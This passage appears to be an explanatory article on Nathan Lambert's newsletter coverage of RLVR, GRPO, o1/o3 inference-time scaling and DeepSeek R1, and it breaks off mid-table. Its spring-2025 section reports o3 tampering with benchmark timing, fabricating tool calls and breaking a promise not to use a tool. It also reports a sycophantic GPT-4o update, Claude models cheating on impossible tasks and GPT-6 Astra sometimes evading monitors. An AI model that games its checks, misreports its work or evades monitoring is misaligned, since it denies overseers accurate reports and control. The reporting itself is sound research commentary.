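# Interconnects on reasoning models, inference-time scaling and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

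## Background: the newsletter and the training method called RLVR

Interconnects is the newsletter of Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher who writes one to three times a week about new AI models and how companies train them. Since September 2024 he has often written about reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They learn to do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes an attempt, gets a score, and shifts toward whatever scored well. Lambert also builds such models. He led post-training work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit lab in Seattle, until June 2026, and is now executive director of Trillium Labs, a non-profit that does open research on training. *Tülu 3* (2024), a paper from his time at Ai2 by Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, gave one kind of reinforcement learning its lasting name, reinforcement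 learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Lambert knows from his own training runs what tends to work or break, which makes his guesses about secretive companies better than most. But he is also assessing a method on which part of his reputation rests, and he discloses that he has been a paid adviser to two AI companies, Mercor and Arcee AI, since June 2026.

### From predicting text to pleasing a judge

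A language model is first trained to predict text. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, explains that the model reads text as tokens, which are words or chunks of words, and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. It produces a passage by repeating this step. A model with only this training is called a base model. Given a question, it may well continue with three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Post-training is everything developers do after that first stage to make the model useful. It usually starts with supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

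Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that judges prefer. Judges pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the winner the higher score. In the standard formula, a one-point lead means a predicted chance of about 73 percent that a judge would prefer that answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Despite the name, the judges need not be human. For Tülu 3, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the answers.

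A reward model only approximates the judgments it was trained on, though, so a language model that trains against it for long enough will find answers that score well but that nobody likes. Researchers call this over-optimization. The usual way to limit it is to penalize the language model for drifting too far from its state before reinforcement learning began. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers. Tülu 3 used DPO for its preference stage, mostly because it needed less compute. In the team's comparison, DPO took about 4 hours on one machine, while full reinforcement learning against a reward model took about 28 hours on two and scored slightly lower.

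### Swapping the reward model for a check

RLVR keeps the machinery of RLHF and changes where the score comes from. Nobody asks a network how good an answer looks. A program, the verifier, checks whether the answer is right. Lambert and colleagues write the goal as follows:

maximize the average of v(x, y) − β · KL[π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x)]

The prompt is x and the model's answer is y. The verifier v returns 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The team settled on 10 after some pilot runs and never tuned it. The model in training is π, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under π to its probability under π_ref, averaged over many answers that π has just written. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence,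 and was 0.05 for the final version of the smallest Tülu 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters.

In an example from Lambert's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, part of his course on post-training, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, which is 77. Suppose it writes a solution ending in 77 and is now about 55 times as likely as the frozen copy to write exactly that text. The natural logarithm of 55 is about 4, so the penalty for drift is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, and the total reward is 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. A solution ending in 75, with the same drift, gets 0 − 0.2 = −0.2.

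For any single answer, the penalty is mostly trivial next to a reward of 10. But when many answers are correct, the verifier gives them all the same 10, so the penalty favors the ones whose wording the starting model was more likely to produce.

The training set held 29,946 prompts, each with its own check:

- 7,473 came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The verifier pulls out the last number in the answer and compares it with the known solution.
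- 7,500 came from MATH, a set of competition problems. Here too the verifier extracts the final answer and compares, with some tolerance for how the model formats it.
- 14,973 were ordinary instructions with a checkable constraint attached, such as a demand for exactly three paragraphs. Each type of constraint has its own small checking function.

So half of the prompts in the paper that named RLVR had nothing to do with mathematics. These prompts also show that a verifiable check can miss most of what makes a response good. A program that only counts paragraphs will accept three paragraphs of nonsense, and the paper's appendix includes cases in which the model over-optimized on these constraints. A program can also reject a correct answer. When the team tested its models on a different set of math questions, the models often wrapped their answers in the typesetting code LaTeX, which the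 questions did not call for, and the program that extracts answers failed to read them.

During training, the model could also write only up to a fixed limit of at most 2,048 tokens, and an answer that reached the limit without finishing scored −10. An unfinished answer therefore scored as far below a wrong answer as a wrong answer scored below a right one.

### How a score changes the model

Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the basic update to the product of two factors. The first is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make a given answer more likely, and the second is a number for how good the answer was. A positive number makes the answer more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely.

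The raw reward is a poor choice for that number because it doesn't account for how well the model usually does on the question. A 10 is informative if the model almost always fails the question, but not if it always gets it right. Algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the expected reward. They differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

Tülu 3 used proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for RLHF. PPO trains an additional network, the value model, to predict the final score at each token. The advantage is the difference between that prediction and the actual score. This gives a separate signal for every token but requires training and storing a second large network. Lambert and colleagues no longer used the reward model's scores, but they got their best results when they built the value model from an ordinary reward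 model. Adding the reward model's scores to the verifier's made the results noisier and, on GSM8K, worse.

PPO's other contribution is clipping, which limits how much a single lucky or unlucky batch can change the model. An algorithm usually takes several steps on one batch of answers, so after the first step the model differs slightly from the one that wrote them. PPO tracks the ratio between a token's probability now and its probability when the model wrote it, and stops rewarding changes that push the ratio outside a band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. Within a batch, there is then no further gain from raising the ratio above 1.2 for a token with a positive advantage, or from lowering it below 0.8 for one with a negative advantage.

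The algorithm most people now associate with reasoning models is a relative of PPO called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). DeepSeek later used it for its R1 model. GRPO keeps the clipping and throws out the value model. To find out what to expect on a question, it has the model answer the same question many times and takes the average. In the form that appears in, for instance, *CriticSearch* (2025), a paper on training search agents, the advantage of answer i is

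A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r stands for the rewards in the group and std for their standard deviation.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and the eight advantages sum to zero. If right answers earned 10 instead of 1, the mean and the standard deviation would both grow tenfold and the advantages would stay the same. If only one of the eight answers were correct, its advantage would rise to about +2.65, so the algorithm most strongly reinforces solutions the model seldom finds.

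If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question affects the model only through the drift penalty. Questions that are far too easy or too hard therefore waste computation. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) works around this by collecting samples with nonzero advantages in a buffer and updating the model only once the buffer is full.

GRPO also assigns credit less precisely than PPO. As Lambert points out, algorithms without a value model give every token in an answer the same advantage, so when a solution ends correctly, a mistake along the way is reinforced as much as the step that fixed it. The drift penalty in the Tülu 3 formula has turned out to be optional. Many later recipes for reasoning models set its weight, β, to zero, on the theory that a verifier is harder to exploit than a reward model. But Lambert says the penalty is "creeping back"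 in training for long tasks with tools, where it helps keep training stable.

### What the first results looked like

Ai2 released the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models in November 2024, two months after OpenAI's o1, and a 405-billion-parameter version at the end of January 2025. All three started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Their scores are far below what current models reach, but they remain useful because Ai2 published results from before and after the RLVR stage, which the big companies rarely do. In this table, "before" is the DPO model from which RLVR started. IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions with checkable constraints, and the 405B average leaves out safety.

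| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after | 405B before | 405B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Average | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 80.0 |

The gains at the two smaller sizes are modest. The 8B model improved on the three skills RLVR trained but lost 1.7 points on safety, leaving its average 0.4 points higher. At 70B, the GSM8K score did not change, probably because there was little room for improvement. DPO, the earlier stage, had raised the 8B model's MATH score from 31.5 to 42.0, while RLVR added only 1.7 points. Even these gains may be slightly overstated, because the team saved the 8B model at regular intervals and kept the version that did best on MATH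 and IFEval, two of the tests in the table.

Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) reports that RLVR improved MATH more for the 405B model than for the smaller ones, raising its score from 59.9 to 67.3. But DPO had lowered the score from 63.4, so nearly half of the 7.4-point gain only reversed that drop, and the net improvement over the supervised model was 3.9 points. The team also dropped GSM8K and the constraint prompts and trained on MATH alone, so the comparison across sizes cannot separate the effect of a bigger model from that of narrower training data. The run lasted only 75 steps, on 256 GPUs, before the available computing time ran out. The MATH score was still rising, so more training might well have made the gain larger.

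Lambert and colleagues had set aside a second group of benchmarks that they did not look at during development, which makes it possible to check whether the models learned mathematics and instruction-following or just the original tests. On one of them, DeepMind Mathematics, RLVR raised the 8B model's score from 33.0 to 35.4, a slightly larger gain than on MATH itself. That is decent evidence of a small but real improvement in mathematics. The evidence for instruction-following is weaker. The team wrote 52 new constraints in the style of IFEval, and the 8B model scored 24.3 on them, compared with 82.4 on the original test. RLVR had raised the score on the new constraints by only 0.4. Other companies' models showed a similar gap, and the team concluded that models in general overfit to the familiar constraints.

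The paper's experiments on drift may have aged best. The team trained many versions of the 8B model on GSM8K, varying β, the penalty on drift, from 0.1 to 0.001. Models drifted more when the penalty was lower, and those that drifted furthest from their starting point usually had lower average scores across all the tests. The exception was the runs that added a reward model's scores, where the largest drift went with the highest average. Some 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K, nearly two points above the released model, but the team rejected them because they had become worse at other tasks, which the arithmetic verifier didn't measure.

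### An old idea with a new name

Tülu 3 introduced the name RLVR, but much of the idea came from earlier work. Podcast notes and lectures often treat Tülu 3 as the origin of the method; Latent Space's *The RLVR Revolution*, for example, describes RLVR as "first proposed" there. Tülu 3 calls RLVR novel but also describes it as a simplified form of earlier work, and it closely resembles several older methods. STaR, from 2022, had a model write out its reasoning, used the known answers to pick out the reasoning that worked, trained on that, and repeated the cycle. Quiet-STaR extended this to ordinary text, rewarding reasoning that made the following text easier to predict. VinePPO, from 2024, already used right-or-wrong rewards on GSM8K and MATH. Other groups had trained models to program by running the code and rewarding what worked.

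Tülu 3 mostly packaged existing ideas, which counts for a good deal in this field. The team used an off-the-shelf algorithm, scored fresh answers as the model produced them, went beyond mathematics, made RLVR one stage in training a general-purpose assistant, and released the code and data. Lambert's own claims have been fairly consistent with this. In *Tülu 3*, the Interconnects post that announced the models, he called RLVR the most exciting part of the release but also related it to VinePPO and Quiet-STaR. Two years later, in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, Lambert (2026) credited the paper with having "coined" the term.

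The launch post also mentioned o1 and promised more on how RLVR related to similar models. Lambert's team already had the basic loop working on answers of up to a couple of thousand tokens, but did not turn it into a reasoning model until Olmo 3, a year later. "We were too slow to react to reasoning models," he wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, "given we had been doing similar stuff with Tülu 3".

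## September 2024 to January 2025: two explanations of o1 and o3

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, but disclosed little about how it had trained the model. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), credits a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" but omits the rewards and the training data. Its main evidence is two plots of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. Accuracy rises with the computation used for reinforcement learning in one plot and with the computation o1 uses to think about each question in the other. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each further gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computation already used.

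The second plot shows inference-time scaling, which means using more computation to get better answers when the model is run. The model can use that computation to write one longer chain of thought or to produce many separate answers, from which a rule picks one. The simplest rule is a majority vote, which returns the most common answer. On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 74 percent with one answer per question, 83 percent with a majority vote among 64 answers, and 93 percent when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000.

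Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one, even if most attempts fail. If a model is right 40 percent of the time and its errors are spread over dozens of different numbers, the vote will nearly always pick the right answer. Voting adds little when a model seldom finds the right answer. GPT-4o's AIME score, for example, rose only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent with 64 votes.

But the plot shows accuracy for single answers, so voting can't explain it. Something must have varied in how o1 produced each answer, and OpenAI didn't say what.

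### The first account: a search over steps

In *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, published on Interconnects the same month, Lambert first guessed that o1 searched for its answers. He thought OpenAI had trained it with process rewards, which score each step of the reasoning, while an outcome reward scores only the final answer.

Suppose a twelve-step solution goes wrong at step 9. An outcome reward indicates only that the solution failed. A process reward model would give the first eight steps high scores and the ninth a low one. The developers could then keep the first eight steps and have the language model rewrite the rest several times. Lambert took the idea from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an earlier OpenAI paper. He expected OpenAI to combine it with a check of the final answer, and probably with a penalty for length.

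He thought something similar happened when people used o1. At each step, the model would write several candidates, rate them and continue from the best. OpenAI would fix the number of candidates for customers but could raise it in its own tests, which would explain the plot. One network might both write and rate the candidates.

Part of Lambert's evidence was o1's price. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, which Lambert compared to the prices of Anthropic's large Claude 3 Opus, though he doubted that o1 was any bigger than GPT-4o. Customers also paid for the hidden reasoning tokens, so long answers would cost more even without a higher price per token. He concluded that o1 must be doing extra computation for each token, such as generating candidates that customers never saw. He also thought the plot implied that OpenAI had a setting it could adjust,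 which ordinary text generation seemed to lack. And in the few chains of thought that OpenAI published, o1 expressed doubt about its reasoning and changed course, whereas earlier language models tended to continue with a mistake once they had made it.

An OpenAI employee had contradicted this account in a question session for developers, saying that o1 was a "model" and "not a system". Lambert reported the remark but thought it "may not tell the whole story". He also noticed details that fit a single model better. The published chains only moved forward, and charging by the token would be awkward if each step triggered a varying number of calls to a reward model. He warned that some of his account was uncertain.

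The price of o1 turned out to be the weakest of Lambert's clues, because it reflects what customers will pay as well as what the model costs to run. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores, and charged $2.19 per million output tokens, about one twenty-seventh of o1's price. Lambert then attributed o1's price to the expense of serving long contexts and to OpenAI's lack of competitors at the time.

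### The second account: one long chain

On December 4, 2024, Lambert reversed his position in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. He argued that OpenAI had presented o1 in a way that made people believe it used search, and he asked whether reinforcement learning with outcome rewards could have produced the model on its own. He was responding to a lecture in which Sasha Rush listed four possible ingredients: guessing and checking, process rewards, search like that of the game-playing program AlphaZero, and learning to correct mistakes. Lambert dropped process rewards and search and kept the other two.

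In the new account, OpenAI trains o1 with something much like RLVR, on a large set of prompts with checkable answers. The search happens during training, when the model tries many routes to an answer and the updates reinforce those that worked. When a user asks a question, o1 writes a single chain of thought. It checks its work and starts over because those habits earned rewards in training.

His best evidence came from his own lab, where the Tülu 3 team kept running RLVR well after it stopped being useful and the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer. That training used neither process rewards nor search, so self-correction in o1's published chains was no longer a reason to suspect that o1 used either.

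The reversal was less complete than the title suggests. Lambert still supposed that when a reasoning chain ended in a wrong answer, OpenAI had another language model find the error and write a better next step. He conceded that this was close in spirit to process rewards, and he could imagine OpenAI using actual process rewards to create early training examples. He had no direct evidence for either idea.

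Lambert said his first account came from taking OpenAI's statements at face value. A reader replied under the post that the same approach had led him to the opposite conclusion, because OpenAI had said outright that o1 was a model, not a system. The reader had a point, since Lambert had given more weight to what the plot seemed to imply than to what the staff had said.

### Drawing the plot without a search

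The new account still had to explain how accuracy could rise with thinking time if OpenAI had no dial to turn. Lambert's answer was that the lengths of a model's answers vary anyway, and that OpenAI could have sorted them afterwards. With invented numbers, the procedure goes like this:

1. Have the model answer each of 15 exam questions 100 times, without telling it how long to think. This yields 1,500 answers of many different lengths.
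2. Sort the answers into groups by length, such as 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, 4,000 to 8,000, and 8,000 to 16,000.
3. Within each group, calculate the share of correct answers for each question, then average those shares across the questions.
4. Plot each group's average against its length, on a logarithmic axis.

If longer attempts at the same question succeed more often, the points rise from left to right, as in OpenAI's plot.

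For the third step, Lambert says only that each prompt should have enough answers, but without a fair balance of questions in every group, the curve could easily slope the wrong way, because models think longer about hard questions. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1*, the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, that R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Suppose a model solves an easy question 90 percent of the time in 3,000 tokens, and a hard one 30 percent of the time in 20,000. If the two are pooled, accuracy falls from 90 to 30 percent as length grows, even if extra thinking helps on both.

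So a single chain of thought could produce a plot like OpenAI's, though that doesn't show how OpenAI made it. Lambert suggested another possibility, a prompt that states how much the model may write.

### What 1,024 samples cost

The idea of a search came back on December 20, 2024, when OpenAI previewed o3. o3 had done very well on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People find most of them easy. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had tested o3 at two settings, and the more expensive one seemed to cost thousands of dollars per puzzle.

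In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), Lambert estimated that cost by eye from a chart at about $5,000 per puzzle. At o1's price of $60 per million tokens, that buys roughly 80 million tokens, far more than any model could write in one chain. But ARC Prize had also said that the expensive setting used 1,024 samples, which works out to about 78,000 tokens per sample, a plausible length for one chain of thought.

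ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the token counts, which allow a more direct calculation. The last column here is the total divided by the number of puzzles and samples.

| Puzzle set | Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 100 puzzles | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | about 56,000 |
| Semi-private, 100 puzzles | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | about 56,000 |
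| Public, 400 puzzles | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | about 46,000 |
| Public, 400 puzzles | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | about 23,000 |

Lambert's figure was too high because he overestimated the cost. At $60 per million, 5.7 billion tokens come to $3,420 per puzzle. He added ARC Prize's count to his post the same day.

On the semi-private set, the two settings fit his account closely. The expensive setting generated 1,024 answers instead of 6, or 171 times as many, and ARC Prize reports that it used about 172 times the computation. The extra money therefore paid for more answers of the same length. The public set fits less well, because the answers there were only half as long at the expensive setting, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why.

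François Chollet, who created the test and co-founded ARC Prize, had guessed instead that o3 searched through possible chains of thought, perhaps like AlphaZero, "presumably guided by some kind of evaluator model". On this view, each puzzle took tens of millions of tokens because the search explored and abandoned so many paths. Chollet said he was speculating, and the token counts can be explained without a search. A search that went deeper as its budget grew would probably not use the same 56,000 tokens per sample at both settings.

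An evaluator could still have scored the 1,024 finished answers and picked a winner, as OpenAI had done with 1,000 AIME answers in September. This would not have added to the count. Lambert's view that o3 took a majority vote rested partly on a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis about o1 pro, a more expensive version of o1. Sampling a thousand chains and choosing among their answers is itself a kind of search, even if nothing guides it.

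Lambert also thought o3 might have a base model two to five times larger than o1's, partly because that would explain ARC Prize's costs. But those costs can't support that conclusion, because ARC Prize had apparently calculated them by multiplying o3's token count by o1's price. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, by the programmer Simon Willison, records one of the original figures, $6,677 for the cheaper run on the public set. Divided by 111 million tokens, that is $60 per million, which was o1's list price.

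### The December scores and the released model

o3's results were startling at the time. GPT-4o had scored 5 percent on ARC-AGI. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 25 percent on FrontierMath, a six-week-old set of research-level mathematics problems on which the best earlier result was 2 percent, and 71.7 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. With a vote among an undisclosed number of samples, o3 reached a rating of 2727 on the programming-contest site Codeforces, which would place it among roughly the top 200 human competitors.

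The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the December version. It used less computation, and outside testers got lower scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41 percent on the semi-private puzzles at low reasoning and 53 percent at medium. At the high setting, o3 failed to return most of its answers. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored below 3 percent. OpenAI had also trained the December version on 75 percent of the public training puzzles, but said it had not trained the released version directly on the test.

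Epoch AI, the research institute that built FrontierMath, measured about 10 percent, according to Dataconomy. The December figure could still be accurate. OpenAI's research chief had said at the time that reaching it took "aggressive test-time compute settings". In the notes to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI adds that OpenAI may have used better supporting software and may have tested on a different set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. OpenAI had also commissioned and paid for the benchmark, as Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

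Both tests have since lost most of their difficulty. Adaline's *ARC-AGI In 2026* reports that several systems had scored above 85 percent on the original ARC-AGI by January 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a score of 88 percent on the hardest tier of a corrected FrontierMath.

### DeepSeek tries the simple recipe

DeepSeek made R1 freely available on January 20, 2025, and published a paper describing its training. R1-Zero was the more revealing model for the dispute over o1. DeepSeek trained it from its V3 base model with reinforcement learning alone, without example solutions to imitate. DeepSeek used the GRPO algorithm, sampling 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded correct final answers and the right format.

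R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, and majority voting raised it to 86.7 percent. The run lasted 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or more than five million answers, whereas Lambert's team had normally trained its Tülu 3 models for hundreds of steps. The chains of thought grew longer without any reward for length. Partway through, DeepSeek raised the limit on each answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. Lambert pointed out in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) that combining R1-Zero's plots of accuracy and length would produce another inference-time scaling curve.

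On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 solved 61.8 percent with an average of 8,793 tokens, and GPT-4o solved 24.7 percent with 711. Guo and colleagues then gave GPT-4o 16 attempts and a vote, which used more tokens in total than R1 but barely changed GPT-4o's score. A model writing a single long chain can notice a mistake and go back, but separate attempts can't build on one another.

However, R1-Zero was unpleasant to use because it mixed English and Chinese and often ignored instructions. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages. The table gives the scores after each stage, with R1-Zero for comparison. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

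| Training stage | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| 1. Supervised finetuning on a few thousand readable chains of thought | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| 2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with a bonus for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| 3. Supervised finetuning on about 800,000 selected answers, a quarter of them to general requests | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
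| 4. Reinforcement learning on both reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The four stages mostly made the model more pleasant to use. R1 beat R1-Zero by only 1.9 points on the AIME and did worse on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, scoring 78.8 percent to R1-Zero's 88.1. In the last stage, DeepSeek used reward models for general requests, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training led the model to exploit them.

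DeepSeek had also tried the techniques in Lambert's first account. With process rewards, the team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a given step was correct, and the model could exploit flaws in a learned judge. The team also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero, which explores branching continuations and uses a value model to decide which to pursue. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, so the team limited how far the search could expand from each point, but the model then got stuck on mediocre solutions. The team also couldn't train a value model good enough to guide the search.

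Guo and colleagues caution that their failures don't show these methods can't work. *DeepSearch*, a paper from later in 2025, gives their caution some support. It added tree search to the RLVR training of a small model (1.5 billion parameters) and reported gains.

R1 shows that the simple recipe is enough. It matched o1 on the 2024 AIME, with 79.8 percent against 79.2, and came close on the 2025 exam, with 75 percent against 80. But the recipe depends on its starting model. DeepSeek's early attempts with two smaller models failed. V3's training text also included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have picked up some of its reasoning from those answers. To test whether that mattered, the team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1. It scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version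 scored 7.9. Reinforcement learning can evidently produce such gains without o1's reasoning to copy.

Lambert took R1 as confirmation that o1, too, "really was, and is, a language model" whose new behavior came from a lot of reinforcement learning. He was probably right, given what OpenAI's staff had said and what he had seen in Tülu 3. But R1 is evidence about DeepSeek's training, and OpenAI could have used process rewards at some point during its own training and still produced a model that writes a single chain of thought and gets the same scores.

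## Spring 2025: o3's odd behaviour and gains from random rewards

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 after extending reinforcement learning from solving problems to using tools. The model had learned when and how to search the web, run Python code or crop an image. Lambert was impressed. While writing his review for Interconnects, he asked o3 for a half-remembered animation of a motorboat in an old video game and got a direct link. A few weeks earlier, he had needed at least 15 minutes to find it himself.

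The clip is a standard illustration of over-optimization. Researchers trained a program to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and instead of finishing the race, it learned to circle a lagoon and hit targets that kept reappearing. Lambert thought o3 had a new form of the same problem.

### Three eras of over-optimization

In the first era, researchers trained agents in simulated worlds, and the agents exploited the simulator. In one of Lambert's early projects, a simulated runner called the half-cheetah turned cartwheels instead of running, because cartwheels moved it forward faster. Lambert blames brittle environments and unrealistic tasks.

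With RLHF, the weak point became the reward model. In *Lecture 9* of his course on post-training, Lambert describes an experiment in which researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. They then trained a language model against one of the smaller reward models. The score from the small reward model kept rising, while the score from the large one rose at first and then fell. In bad cases, over-optimized chat models repeated random words.

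This era continued after reasoning models arrived. In the month it released o3, OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that validated nearly anything, including one user's belief that they were both a god and a prophet. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. A reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had outweighed the main rewards, though the update had done well on the company's standard tests.

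In Lambert's third era, that of RLVR, over-optimization makes models "super effective and even weirder". He thought over-optimization mostly damaged o3's language and explanations and left the results of its work intact. In one example, o3 put an invalid dash character into code.

### What testers found in o3

The research nonprofit METR spent 15 days testing early versions of o3 and its smaller sibling, o4-mini. According to OpenAI's system card, METR caught o3 trying to game the scoring in roughly 1 percent of all attempts; The Decoder puts it at 1 to 2 percent. The rate was much higher on some tasks. In one, o3 had to make a computation on a graphics chip run faster. It successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by replacing the timing functions with ones that recorded an implausibly short time.

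This weakens Lambert's claim that results did not suffer. Rigging the clock improves a program's score without making the program faster. METR counted successful hacks as failures when it estimated how long a task o3 could handle, and o3 still did better than any other public model.

Another group, Transluce, found that o3 invented actions it had supposedly taken while working on a task. Lambert suggested how training might have caused this:

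1. OpenAI rewards o3 for successful tool calls.
2. In one attempt, o3 writes something that looks like a tool call, although no tool runs.
3. The verifier mistakes it for a real, successful call and gives the reward.
4. The update makes such text more likely, so o3 writes more of it and collects more mistaken rewards.

Lambert introduced this conjecture with "maybe" and had no evidence from OpenAI's training runs. He also suggested that OpenAI might have used language models as judges for tasks without an exact check. As Lambert pointed out, the system that runs the tools can always confirm whether an action took place, so developers can catch fake calls by checking its records, but those records would not show whether a judge had accepted a persuasive but wrong answer.

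o3 also made more false statements about people than o1 did. On OpenAI's PersonQA test, its hallucination rate was 33 percent, against 16 percent for o1, though its accuracy was also higher, at 59 percent against 47. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong. That is probably only part of it. If both figures are shares of all the questions, o3 answered 92 percent of them and o1 answered 63 percent. About 36 percent of o3's answers were then wrong, compared with 25 percent of o1's. The extra questions that o3 attempted may have been harder, however, and OpenAI said the cause needed more research.

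Lambert saw nothing "too alarming" in all this, just inefficiency and confusion. At least one result in the system card is harder to dismiss. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, offered o3 administrator rights if it promised not to use a certain tool. o3 promised, then used the tool when it helped with the task. Apollo strongly pushes models toward a goal in such tests, so the result is better evidence that o3 can break a promise like this than of how often it would do so.

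### Has training fixed it?

Lambert was confident that more complex training could reduce the problem, but he expected companies to rush their models out and fix them later. Results from 2026 mostly support him. The table shows how often each model cheated on tasks with no legitimate solution, according to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Impossible task | Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
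|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer | No warning | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Operating a computer | Told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every row, but it still cheated on a fifth of impossible coding problems after an explicit warning. When operating a computer, the older model cheated more after Anthropic told it not to. These rates are not comparable with METR's 1 percent, because most of METR's tasks could be solved honestly.

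OpenAI reports a bigger improvement. It tested whether models exceed their authority when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI credits changes ranging from the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning, which is roughly the kind of fix Lambert had in mind.

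However, Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and under adversarial testing it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehavior being harder to see. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable. In his lecture, Lambert still describes models exploiting graders and test software as a current problem.

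### Rewarding answers by coin flip

If Lambert's conjecture about fake tool calls is right, training with a verifier that is occasionally wrong can give a model strange habits. A month after his o3 review, he wrote about *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model specialized in mathematics, with rewards that did not depend on what it had written. Lambert, a co-author, says he mostly helped work out why this could succeed. In the paper's latest version, from February 2026, random rewards raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewards for correct answers.

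The team also tried rewards that were merely poor. Lambert's May 2025 Interconnects post, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, lists early results. A critique by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quotes somewhat different results, taken from an early abstract. The figures are gains in percentage points.

| What earned the reward | Lambert's post | Early abstract |
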